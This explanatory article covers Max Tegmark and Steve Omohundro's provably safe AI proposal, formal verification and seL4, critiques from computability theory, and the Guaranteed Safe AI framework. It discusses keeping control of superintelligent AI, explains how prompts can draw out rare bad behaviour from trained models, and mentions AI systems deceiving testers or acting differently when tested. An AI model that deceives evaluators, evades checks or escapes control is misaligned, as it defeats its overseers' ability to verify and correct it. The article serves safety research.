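# Max Tegmark's proposals for provably safe AI and for calculating the risk of losing control

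## What it means to prove that a system is safe

Provably safe AI is an approach in which people rely on a powerful system only once a machine-checked mathematical proof shows that it meets requirements that people wrote. In September 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro set out this approach in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) and called it the only path to powerful AI that people can be sure of controlling. In April 2025, Tegmark and three co-authors at MIT addressed the same worry in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) by modelling how often a weaker AI system would succeed in supervising a stronger one. They hoped that more realistic versions of the model would give the probability that powerful AI escapes human control, which they named the Compton constant after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to an apocryphal story, Compton supported the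 Trinity test of July 1945 after estimating the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In May 2025, Tegmark urged AI companies to make a comparable calculation before they release all-powerful systems, as The Guardian reported in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

Tegmark is an MIT professor who works on AI and physics, and he founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, according to the institute's profile *Max Tegmark*. Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto. The 2023 proposal goes back in part to a paper on autonomous technology that he wrote in 2013.

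Both proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Loss of control means that such a system acts in the world and people can no longer stop or correct it. Engels and colleagues want to know how probable that is, while Tegmark and Omohundro want to rule it out. To do so, they propose using formal verification, a branch of computer science that developed in the 1980s to prove properties of hardware and software.

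### A specification, a program and a proof

To verify a program formally, an engineer starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The program itself is called the implementation. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the implementation meets the specification on every possible input. A proof checker is a small program that determines whether each step is valid.

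A first specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers might require only that the output be in order, with no number larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. So does a program that always returns 1, 2, 3. The specification must therefore also require the output to contain exactly the items of the input, each as many times as it occurred there. If it required only that the same values appear in both lists, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still pass.

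Now suppose that the program works as follows. It takes the input items one at a time and puts each into a second list, which starts out empty. The new item goes in front of the first item that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof rests on a claim about the second list: after every step, it is in order and contains exactly the items that the program has taken so far. At the start this is true, since the list is empty and the program has taken nothing. If it is true before a step, it is true after it, because everything in front of the new item is smaller, everything behind it is at least as large, and the list has gained that one item. When the input runs out, the claim is the specification. The input is finite and each step uses up one item, so the program also stops. (A program that ran forever would never return a wrong list, which is why verifiers usually ask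 for a proof of termination as well.)

That argument takes a few lines and covers lists of every length. Programmers use the term "invariant" for a claim like this, which every step preserves. Most of the work of verifying real software is finding and proving invariants. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates part of this work, but in complicated cases its users still have to supply the invariants and the reasons the program terminates.

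### Finding a proof and checking one

To a computer, a proof is a string of symbols. With an alphabet of two symbols there are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, so a proof only 300 symbols long is one of about $10^{90}$ candidates. Checking one candidate takes far less work than searching through them all. According to Metamath's own site, every step of a proof in that formal language applies an axiom or a previously proved statement, so the checker confirms that each step follows from what came before. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a Metamath checker of about 300 lines of Python whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

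The search becomes much easier when the goal can be broken into parts. Finding two proofs of length $n$ requires a search through $2^n + 2^n$ strings, while finding one proof of length $2n$ requires a search through $2^{2n}$. For $n = 20$, that is about two million strings instead of about a trillion. Human programmers already reason this way, with an argument for each component and another for how the components fit together. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to do the same formally.

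Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. An AI system may write a program and a proof that are both too long for any person to read. People do not have to understand either, or trust the system that produced them, as long as they trust the checker and have read the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let AI write the code and the proof but not the proof checker.

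A checker can also have bugs, and a hostile author of proofs would have good reason to look for them. A mistake can go unnoticed in few places in a three-hundred-line program, but the program runs on a Python interpreter, an operating system and a processor that are all far larger. Metamath's users reduce the risk by running several checkers written by different people in different languages, a practice described in the notes to *mmverify.py*, a Python checker originally by Raph Levien. A false theorem would then get through only if every checker had a bug that accepted it.

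### The seL4 microkernel

seL4, an operating-system kernel from Australia, is the best-known demonstration that verification works on practical software. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault there can undermine everything that runs on top of it. A microkernel such as seL4 keeps that part as small as possible and moves the rest of the operating system, including device drivers, into ordinary programs that the kernel isolates from one another.

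*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor), with a proof of 200,000 lines. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, reports that the proof would fill roughly 3,500 printed pages and that it covered 7,500 of the lines of C, leaving out the 1,200 that start the kernel. According to the seL4 Foundation's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel*, the team finished on 29 July 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", the word that marks a statement assumed without a complete proof.

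Klein and colleagues proved functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what its specification allows. They wrote the specification at two levels. The upper level describes what the kernel does but not how. For example, it allows the scheduler, which decides which program thread runs next, to pick any thread that is ready to run, or to idle. The lower level specifies the method, a search through queues in order of priority. The team proved that every step the C code can take matches a step that the lower level permits, and that every step of the lower level matches one in the upper. The proof holds whether the programs running on the kernel are harmless, faulty or malicious. It implies that, as long as its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or fails because of a malformed request. Later work extended the proof, on some processors, to the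 compiled machine code and to security properties, such as that one program cannot alter another's data without authorisation.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that others could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself, five times the work of designing and writing the kernel. Later, one new feature that affected less than 5 per cent of the code broke so many invariants that the team spent about a person-year proving things again. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives the current size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and well over a million lines of proof. He adds that the effort of verification grows with the square of the length of the specification, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody is going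 to verify that much by hand. Tegmark and Omohundro, who call the seL4 effort "gargantuan", hope AI will do the work instead.

The theorem also has premises, which the seL4 Foundation lists in *What the Proofs Assume*:

- The processor behaves as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The remaining assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm processors, is correct, including its handling of the processor's caches.
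- The start-up code leaves the kernel in a proper initial state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information could flow. The foundation knows this to be false, because the model leaves out timing: a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

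Heiser adds that the verification covers seL4 only on a single processor core, and that the multi-core proof is still in progress. This restriction matters for AI, which runs on highly parallel machines. He also says that "all bets are off" if a processor is faulty or if someone makes it misbehave by physically manipulating it.

A specification can be wrong too. Klein and colleagues accept the cynic's point that a proof of this kind only shows that the program has the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the specification was a third the size of the C code and used simpler concepts, so people could examine it more easily. The team has since proved that the specification has certain desirable properties. Heiser concedes that this can never be complete, because people's expectations of a kernel are informal and no one can prove that a specification matches them.

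Even so, the record is very good. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. Over the same period, the project found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the code that relied on assumptions about hardware. The project is reporting on itself, but its code and proofs have been public since 2014, and outsiders have tried to break the system. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited participants to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and none of them succeeded. The contrast between verified and unverified parts of the same kernel, written to the same standard, is probably the strongest practical argument for the method, and it suggests that an attacker would look for flaws in the unverified parts.

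### What testing leaves open

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. A failed test proves that the program has a fault, but a passed test shows only that the program is correct on that input, and there are usually far too many inputs to try. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about $10^{22}$ years. A sorting program that loses an item whenever the list has more than 10,000 entries will pass every test on shorter lists. Attackers search for such faults, which ordinary users might never trigger.

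The seL4 project gives some idea of how many defects can go unnoticed until a program is verified. Student projects and a port to another type of processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144. The comparison is hardly fair, because nobody had set out to test the kernel exhaustively, but many of the defects were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, misreadings of the specification and places that someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the hardware used a particular code to signal that no interrupt was waiting, and one line of the kernel checked for the wrong value. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

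Proof has not made testing unnecessary. The seL4 developers still run hundreds of tests for every change to the code, partly to cover what the proofs leave out and partly to check whether the specification describes the kernel they wanted.

AI systems have even more possible inputs to test. A language model reads text in fragments called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Developers evaluate their models on samples of these prompts. Tegmark and Omohundro consider passing such evaluations necessary but not sufficient for safety, because the evaluations screen only for known risks.

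### Why a neural network is harder to reason about than code

Tegmark and Omohundro divide creating verified software into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. People traditionally did all four, but for jobs such as translation, machine learning now discovers algorithms that outperform anything people know how to program. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain responsible for the specification, with AI helping to make it complete, and want AI to take over writing the code and the proof.

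Machine learning delivers its discoveries in a form that is hard to prove things about. A trained neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how the network turns an input into an output. The arithmetic is well defined, and in principle one could state theorems about it. But the proof about the sorting program worked because the program had parts with a purpose. A person could say that the second list was meant to be in order, and then prove that it was. Good programmers have some such argument in mind when they write code, and verification makes it rigorous. Training adjusts weights until the outputs score well, and no one has such an argument for the result. The weights aren't labelled by purpose, and a single weight may contribute to many different behaviours.

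Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that the inner workings of language models are "far too messy" for easy formal verification, and they expect that the verified systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks. Instead, an AI system would write ordinary code directly, or researchers would extract the algorithm from a trained network and rewrite it as code. Tegmark described a small example of extraction in his 2023 talk. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically converted the learned algorithm into Python, and used Dafny to prove that it adds all numbers correctly, including those that were not in the training data.

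Addition was a convenient choice because everyone agrees on the right answer and can write it down exactly. Most of what people ask of a language model has no such definition. Tegmark and Omohundro leave formalising "don't drive humanity extinct", a complex requirement, for later. They suggest starting with properties that people can already state precisely, such as that nobody accesses a computer without valid credentials.

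## The case that only proof can make powerful AI controllable

The full title of the 2023 paper calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that training an AI system to behave well makes bad behaviour rarer but does not rule it out, and that a capable enough adversary will find whatever remains. No adversary, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, so they conclude that people should make the worst harms provably impossible.

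Tegmark and Omohundro follow the computer security practice of designing against an opponent who is looking for a way in, and they assume that every AGI will hack systems and break codes as well as the best human hackers. The opponent could be an AI system with its own goals or a person using one. A low failure rate offers little protection, because an attacker who knows about a flaw can trigger it every time. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark said that guardrails try to avoid harm, and that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary.

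### What alignment training leaves behind

AI companies shape their models' behaviour mainly by having people judge the models' answers and training the models towards the answers people prefer. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this valuable but inadequate against an adversary, and they cite a theorem from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). The paper treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Training reduces the weight of the bad source, but a prompt that resembles the bad source's text can raise it again, making the model more likely to continue as that source would.

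Suppose the bad source starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. After $n$ sentences, the odds of bad behaviour are about $10^{-6} \times 10^{n}$. Six sentences make the odds even, and three more make them a thousand to one. If further training cut the starting weight by another factor of a million, the attacker would need only six more sentences. Wolf and colleagues prove that as long as the starting weight is above zero and the two sources differ enough, some prompt will bring out the behaviour. They also construct such prompts for Meta's LLaMA models.

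The theorem applies to a real model only to the extent that a mixture of two distinguishable sources describes that model. It also covers only the model itself, so it leaves open whether a separate filter could catch the output. It still supports the first premise, because someone who can choose the input may be able to bring out behavior that is rare but not impossible.

Some AI systems have no such training, or lose it. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, its weights leaked within a week. They also note that an anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. Even if the leading companies are careful, the world's infrastructure has to withstand AI systems that nobody has made safe.

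They also argue that people need to see the proof. A system might be safe even if no one has proved it, but people would then have to act on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. They would accept a fair amount of inconvenience and possibly enormous expense for that assurance. They put the world's annual output at $105 trillion and ask whether survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

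### Five kinds of provably safe object

The plan uses five terms, which Tegmark and Omohundro define roughly as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | Hardware, software, a social arrangement or a combination of these that provably meets a formal specification | A laboratory whose doors, machines and software all meet one |
| Provably compliant hardware | A physical device that provably meets a formal specification | A lock that opens if and only if someone uses a correct key |
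| Proof-carrying code | Software that comes with a proof that running it meets a formal specification | A program whose proof a chip can check before running it |
| Provable contract | Secure hardware that allows an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification | A controller that decides whether a drone may take off |
| Provable meta-contract | Secure hardware that controls how people create or change provable contracts | A voting procedure for amending a contract |

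The paper uses "provably compliant hardware" in two senses. In one place, it means any device that provably meets a specification, which would include a simple lock. In another, it means a device whose operation is governed by a provable contract. The second meaning matters more to the plan because it lets the hardware control access to other things.

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification chosen by the recipient, who checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. Early uses involved modest properties such as type safety, which stops a program from, for example, treating text as a memory address. Tegmark and Omohundro expect machine learning to find proofs too complex for people, which would let the method cover far more.

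Provable contracts generalise the "smart contracts" used on blockchains, which are programs that carry out a transaction once certain conditions hold. They would control machines instead of entries in a shared ledger. Before a machine acts, its contract might check a cryptographic signature or the proof attached to a piece of code. Ordinary contracts rely on the threat of legal action, but Tegmark and Omohundro want a device that physically cannot break its contract. They compare its rules to laws of physics, saying that running software on it without a proof would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. At the top of a hierarchy of contracts, a meta-contract might encode basic human values that every other contract must satisfy.

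### The path from discovery to deployment

Tegmark and Omohundro propose three steps:

1. Use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. Use AI to turn these into proof-carrying code.
3. Create a global industry standard for hardware and operating systems that run only proof-carrying code, with stricter specifications for riskier uses.

They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the chips that run AI, the factories that make those chips and the factories' suppliers.

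The second step usually discards the neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro call this part of their view controversial. They argue that networks are better than other software at learning but lose this advantage once training ends. During training, a computer can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error, so it can improve the network gradually. Nobody can adjust a Python program gradually in this way, and searching through all possible programs would take far too long. Once the network has found a good algorithm, however, conventional code could run it at least as fast. If they are right, verification need not reduce performance, but their claim remains a conjecture for anything as complex as a language model.

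They also worry that an AI system might have to reach the level of AGI before it could write out most of what it knows as code, and that by then it might be too late. So they also want a second AI system to study the first one's network from outside.

A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor found the strategy plausible but raised a more immediate problem in October 2023. Training a neural network means running it many times before anyone has proved anything about it, so if powerful chips run only proved code, it is unclear how anyone could train the next network. The reviewer suggested proving that the training program lets no information about the network escape except through the process that checks its safety. He doubted this would be easy, and added that developers would find it harder to learn why a proof had failed if they could not test the unproved network.

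### A bioterrorist attack, stage by stage

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the plan with a scenario from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks. A terrorist group uses AI to design a dangerous virus, hires a laboratory to make it, releases it from AI-controlled drones and spreads its message through AI-run social media accounts. They would demand a proof or certificate at every stage:

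- The AI system that designs biological molecules would produce a design only with a proof that it was safe for people.
- The chips in data centres would run an AI program only if it had a safety certificate.
- Chip factories would sell only chips that made this check.
- The machines that synthesise DNA would operate only with a proof of safety.
- The drones would fly only with a proof of safety.
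- Social media accounts would need proof that a human was behind them.

The group needs a design, a product and a way to release it, so a check that holds at any one of these points stops the attack. This makes the plan less fragile than one that relies on a single proof about a single AI system. But some checks are much harder than others. A computer can determine whether a program carries a valid certificate, while proving that a molecule is safe for people would require a mathematical model of human biology.

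Most of the checks also apply to machines that an AI system might use, and they would work the same way whatever the system's goals. The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes read the approach as focusing less on the AI itself than on its output. The paper partly supports this reading. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even an inscrutable AI system can be required to supply safety proofs for the actions it recommends, but they later describe a world in which every deployed AGI consists of proof-carrying code. The first plan requires identifying every dangerous kind of action and putting a gatekeeper in front of it, while the second requires rebuilding the AI.

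### From the absence of a proof to the existence of an attack

Tegmark and Omohundro use Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that nothing less than proof is enough. The theorem concerns first-order logic, the standard language for formal mathematics. It implies that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of those axioms, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies them. A statement with no proof must therefore be false in at least one model. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computer has only a finite number of states, and they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

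A laboratory airlock shows why finiteness matters. Its inner and outer doors can each be open or closed, which makes four states, and the unsafe state is the one with both doors open. If both doors start closed and the controller opens a door only when the other is closed, the airlock can move from the starting state only to one of the two states with one door open, and from there only back to the start. The list of these three states is a proof of safety, because it contains the starting state, no permitted move leads out of it, and the unsafe state is not on it. If the controller instead opens the outer door without checking the inner one, someone can attack the system in two moves by opening the inner door and then the outer one.

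The same method works for any system with finitely many states. A checker starts with the initial states, adds every state reachable in one move, and repeats until no new states appear. This must eventually happen because the number of states is finite. If the final list contains no unsafe state, it is an invariant that proves the system is safe. Otherwise, the moves that led to an unsafe state are an attack. Every such system therefore has either a proof of safety or an attack. The argument doesn't really require Gödel's theorem, only a complete list of states and moves.

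The argument fails for a computer with unlimited memory. Such a computer could run a program that works through every possible proof in standard mathematics, looking for a contradiction, and unlocks a door if it finds one. If standard mathematics is consistent, the program will never unlock the door. But Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem implies that standard mathematics cannot then prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the door will stay locked, even though it will. A real computer's memory would eventually fill up, so a complete list of its states would in principle show whether the door stays locked.

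So the step is valid for one finite system with an exact description. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint hostile to the idea of verifying AGI, accepts this because exhaustive search can in principle settle whether any fixed finite system is safe. He adds that the step does not extend to all finite systems at once. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list every statement that is true of all finite structures. Therefore, in any given system of axioms, some true statements about all possible finite computers have no proof, even though each computer could in principle be checked.

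### Proofs too long to write and flaws too rare to find

A computer with one gigabyte of memory has $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits, so nobody will ever list them all. Proofs avoid checking every state by finding a pattern, as the proof about the sorting program did when it covered lists of every length in a few lines. But nothing guarantees that a safe system has such a pattern. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about $10^{44}$ positions. A computer that examined a billion of them every second would need about $3 \times 10^{27}$ years to check them all. He notes that checking a fixed finite system is, in the worst case, PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general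 solution. They also believe a related conjecture, which would imply that some safe programs have no proof of reasonable length, so a better way of searching for proofs would not help.

This weakens the inference from "no proof" to "unsafe". Someone who fails to find a proof cannot tell whether the system is flawed or the proof is merely out of reach. The reviewer on Bayesian Investor similarly argued that the inference is reasonable if people ask for exactly the safety properties they need and search for proofs with unlimited computing power. He thought they were much more likely to ask for too much, in which case the lack of a proof would be little evidence of danger, or for too little, in which case a proof would not make them safe.

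This difficulty is less serious for the plan than for the argument, because engineers can choose designs that are easy to prove things about rather than try to verify whatever system they have. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend creating the code and the proof together. People would still have to do without some systems that are safe and useful but have no proof that anyone can find.

A flaw can also exist without being usable. Suppose that a login system accepts a secret key of 128 random bits. There is certainly a way for an intruder to get in, which is to guess the key. At a trillion guesses a second, this would take about five billion billion years on average. The statement "no intruder will ever get in" is false of this system and has no proof, yet the system is secure in any sense that matters. (Tegmark and Omohundro's own specification, that nobody gains access without valid credentials,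 is provable here only because a guessed key counts as valid.)

Much of modern security has flaws of this kind. Digital signatures are secure only if certain mathematical problems take too long to solve, and nobody has proved that they do. A provable contract that checks signatures depends on the same assumption. If a superintelligent system found a fast way to solve these problems, it would not have done anything that has been proved impossible.

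Tegmark and Omohundro can make their case without assuming that every flaw can be found. In one passage, they say only that malicious AGIs are very likely to find the vulnerabilities of a system that has no proof. This is an empirical prediction about how good AI will become at searching, and Gödel's theorems don't support it. It is reasonable for ordinary software, in which people keep finding flaws that experts missed for years, but much weaker for a well-chosen 128-bit key.

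### When the proof is right and the system is still insecure

The list of states describes a model of the system, but an attacker targets the system itself. For example, WPA2, a protocol that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic, had formal security proofs for two of its core parts: the exchange in which a device and a router agree on a key, and the encryption that uses the key. In 2017, more than a decade after the protocol came into use, researchers showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which undermined the encryption. Both proofs were correct, but they did not cover the interaction between the two parts, which the attack exploited. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect the attack. The protocol's specification fills more than three thousand pages, and the model had to include several mechanisms that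 interact in subtle ways.

In seL4, such gaps could lie in the assumptions behind the proof. The seL4 Foundation argues that listing these assumptions is useful because anyone deciding whether to trust a system can then examine a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code.

Omohundro wrote in reply to comments on the review that mathematical proof and the laws of physics are the only two absolute guarantees people have. But a proof about a physical device relies on a description of the device, which may be wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of unsolved problems includes bounding the error when a mathematical model approximates a physical system, making sensors reliable when an attacker may have altered one of them, and proving that a device would detect every physically possible attempt to tamper with it. Until someone solves these problems, "provably impossible"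 will mean impossible in the model, but not necessarily in the device itself.

### Theorems against verifying general AI

Some critics argue that the plan is mathematically impossible. Gumbau Mezquita starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. He extends the result to AI systems that rewrite their own code. Under certain conditions on how the system changes, no algorithm can tell in every case whether the next version will keep a safety property of the current version. He concludes that people can certify a system as permanently safe only once its behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

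Proof-carrying code largely avoids this objection. The theorems rule out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. A proof checker doesn't have to do that, because it rejects any program without a valid proof, including many safe ones. A self-modifying system could submit each new version with a new proof and keep running the old version until the checker accepted the new one. Some changes would have no proof, so the system could not make them. Gumbau Mezquita treats proof-carrying code as a form of containment that gives up generality, speed or exactness, which describes its limitations better than his claim that verifiably safe AGI is out of reach.

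*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that, under strict definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. A safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one that people assume is safe, and an AGI always matches or exceeds human ability. The proofs resemble Alan Turing's argument that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Someone could write a program that asks the AI system whether the program will run forever, and stops as soon as the system answers yes. That answer would be false, so a safe system can never give it. A person who trusts the system can therefore work out that the program will run forever, and because the system cannot say this, it falls short of human ability and is not an AGI.

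The paper proves results of this kind for verifying programs, planning and determining whether a path exists through a network. It also acknowledges that real deployments could use looser, more practical definitions. People could probably accept an AI system that failed to answer a few contrived questions, but the result matters more to anyone who hopes that a guarantee won't reduce what a system can do.

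### The only path, or the only guaranteed path

Tegmark and Omohundro state their conclusion more strongly in some parts of their paper than in others. In the title, they call proof the only path to controllable AGI. In the abstract, they call it the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. In the body, they write that it is likely the only way to avoid existential risk, and later that it may be the only guaranteed solution to the problem of control.

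The claim about guarantees is close to true by definition. If a guarantee means certainty that no adversary can violate a property, only a proof can provide one, and even then only for the system as modelled. The title's claim also requires that people cannot control a system without a guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which humanity has extremely high confidence that it is safe. In the first world, people have kept control of AI without a proof, whether they were lucky or had good but inconclusive evidence.

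Tegmark and Omohundro's comparison with medicine also fits poorly with the title's claim that only proof can make powerful AI controllable. They want AI companies to show that their systems meet safety standards before release, as drug companies must in the United States. But drug regulators accept statistical evidence from trials, and some approved drugs turn out to be harmful. An AI system, unlike a drug, might try to deceive the people testing it. That is a strong reason to distrust ordinary testing of a system that may be hostile, but it does not show that every method short of proof will fail.

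In the talk where he said that trying is not enough, Tegmark also asked for a law against AGI without provable safety bounds, or "without quantitative safety bounds at least". A developer could meet the weaker version of this demand by showing a quantitative bound, which limits how likely a harm is. The paper's list of things that researchers should develop also includes proofs that the probabilities of bad outcomes are below a stated limit. Its best argument is that people who prefer another approach should explain in detail how they would keep control of a system more intelligent than themselves.

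### Starting with specifications that people can write

Nobody knows how to state "do not harm humans" in mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that provable safety can bring large benefits before anyone does, through easy specifications such as the one about valid credentials. Serious flaws keep turning up even in basic software such as Secure Shell, which people use to log in to remote machines. Proofs about such software would make it harder for criminals to steal a powerful AI system. They would also verify encrypted messaging, critical infrastructure and blockchains, the last so that a future AI could not steal cryptocurrency on a massive scale. This work would give researchers practice for the harder problems.

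A specification that is easy to write may leave out much of what safety requires, as one of their examples shows. They report that for 15 years the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". A lock that provably opens if and only if someone enters the correct code would still have opened for anyone who guessed eight zeros. The specification would also have needed to cover how people choose the code and who knows it.

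In his replies to commenters, Omohundro went further, saying he believed coarse constraints were enough to prevent existentially bad outcomes. For software, he listed properties such as never reading or writing memory outside the permitted area and never revealing private information. For cars, planes and robots, he suggested rules against crashing into things or harming people. The first versions would mostly be existing human rules, such as those for biohazard laboratories, in a form a computer could check. He agreed that deciding which actions to control, and by what rules, was "not at all trivial", and wanted it to become one of humanity's main activities for the next decade.

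Other commenters doubted that the coarse rules were as simple as they sounded, since nobody can yet define "virus" or "help" as a property of an AI system's inputs and outputs. One of them examined which AI systems people would have to trust under the plan. Suppose people write "nobody can fly this plane into a building" and an AI system translates the sentence into formal mathematics. A second AI system can then write the software and the proof without anyone having to trust it, but people have to trust the first system unless they can read its mathematics well enough to see that it means what they intended. Tegmark and Omohundro propose leaving the specification to people, which works as long as it is short enough for them to understand. "No login without valid credentials" is short enough, but it doesn't protect against a system that someone has already given the credentials.

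## The more moderate case for bounded guarantees

A login rule concerns only a computer's inputs and outputs. Whether a system with valid credentials does harm depends on the effects of its actions, and proving anything about those effects requires a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) made such a description one of the three parts of a framework that requires less than the 2023 proposal did. The paper's 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Under their framework, a developer doesn't always have to prove that harm is impossible. An upper limit on its probability can be enough, provided that the developer states the assumptions behind it.

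Bounded guarantees are modelled on the regulation of aircraft and nuclear power stations, where society can set a limit on how often accidents of a given size may happen each year. Testing can also provide an estimate of the failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But this estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The assumption also fails if an AI system recognises a test and behaves differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want an explicit model of the conditions, which other people can examine and dispute.

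### World model, specification and verifier

The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the states that might follow, with their probabilities where these are known. The safety specification $\psi$ defines which outcomes are acceptable. It gives a score between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy $\pi$, which is the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions. For example, the score might be the probability that a factory stays within its safety limits for a year. The verifier is an algorithm that calculates or estimates this score, written $\psi(\pi, m)$, or gives a range for it. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range, which ideally the public would help to set.

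The AI system can remain a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. Replacing the network with verified code, which Tegmark and Omohundro preferred in 2023, becomes one option among several.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Each of the three parts has its own scale, so the same number means different things for different parts.

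| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The verdict of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | A standard set of tests |
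| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few manageable properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
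| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

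A verifier has to reach at least level 8 to give a strong guarantee. Formal proofs don't need level 10, because people only have to trust the proof checker. A developer can also mix levels, such as a very exact model of a robot's sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the looser model could list everything a person might do, so the verifier has to prove the system safe in each case without predicting which one will happen.

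Their examples vary widely in difficulty. One is translating a program from C into Rust, where the specification is that both versions do the same thing and the new one lacks certain security flaws. Another is a medical adviser, for which the world model is "a model of the human body". A third is an AI system that designs ways to stabilise the climate. Engineers already write specifications for tasks like the first, but nobody has a formal definition of good medical advice. A simplified definition of "harm" might match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail when a capable system searches for actions that the definition doesn't count as harmful.

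### A worked bound for a chemical reactor

Suppose a neural network controls the cooling of a chemical reactor and decides once a minute whether to run it. The specification is that the temperature must not exceed 150 degrees at any time during a year. According to the world model, the temperature rises by at most 9 degrees a minute with the cooling off and doesn't rise with the cooling on. A small program between the network and the plant turns on the cooling whenever the temperature is above 140 degrees, whatever the network has decided.

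Like the proof for the sorting program, this one uses an invariant, which is that the temperature is never above 149 degrees. We assume this is true at the start of some minute. If the temperature is 140 or less, it can reach at most 149 by the end. If it is higher, the cooling is on and the temperature doesn't rise. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works.

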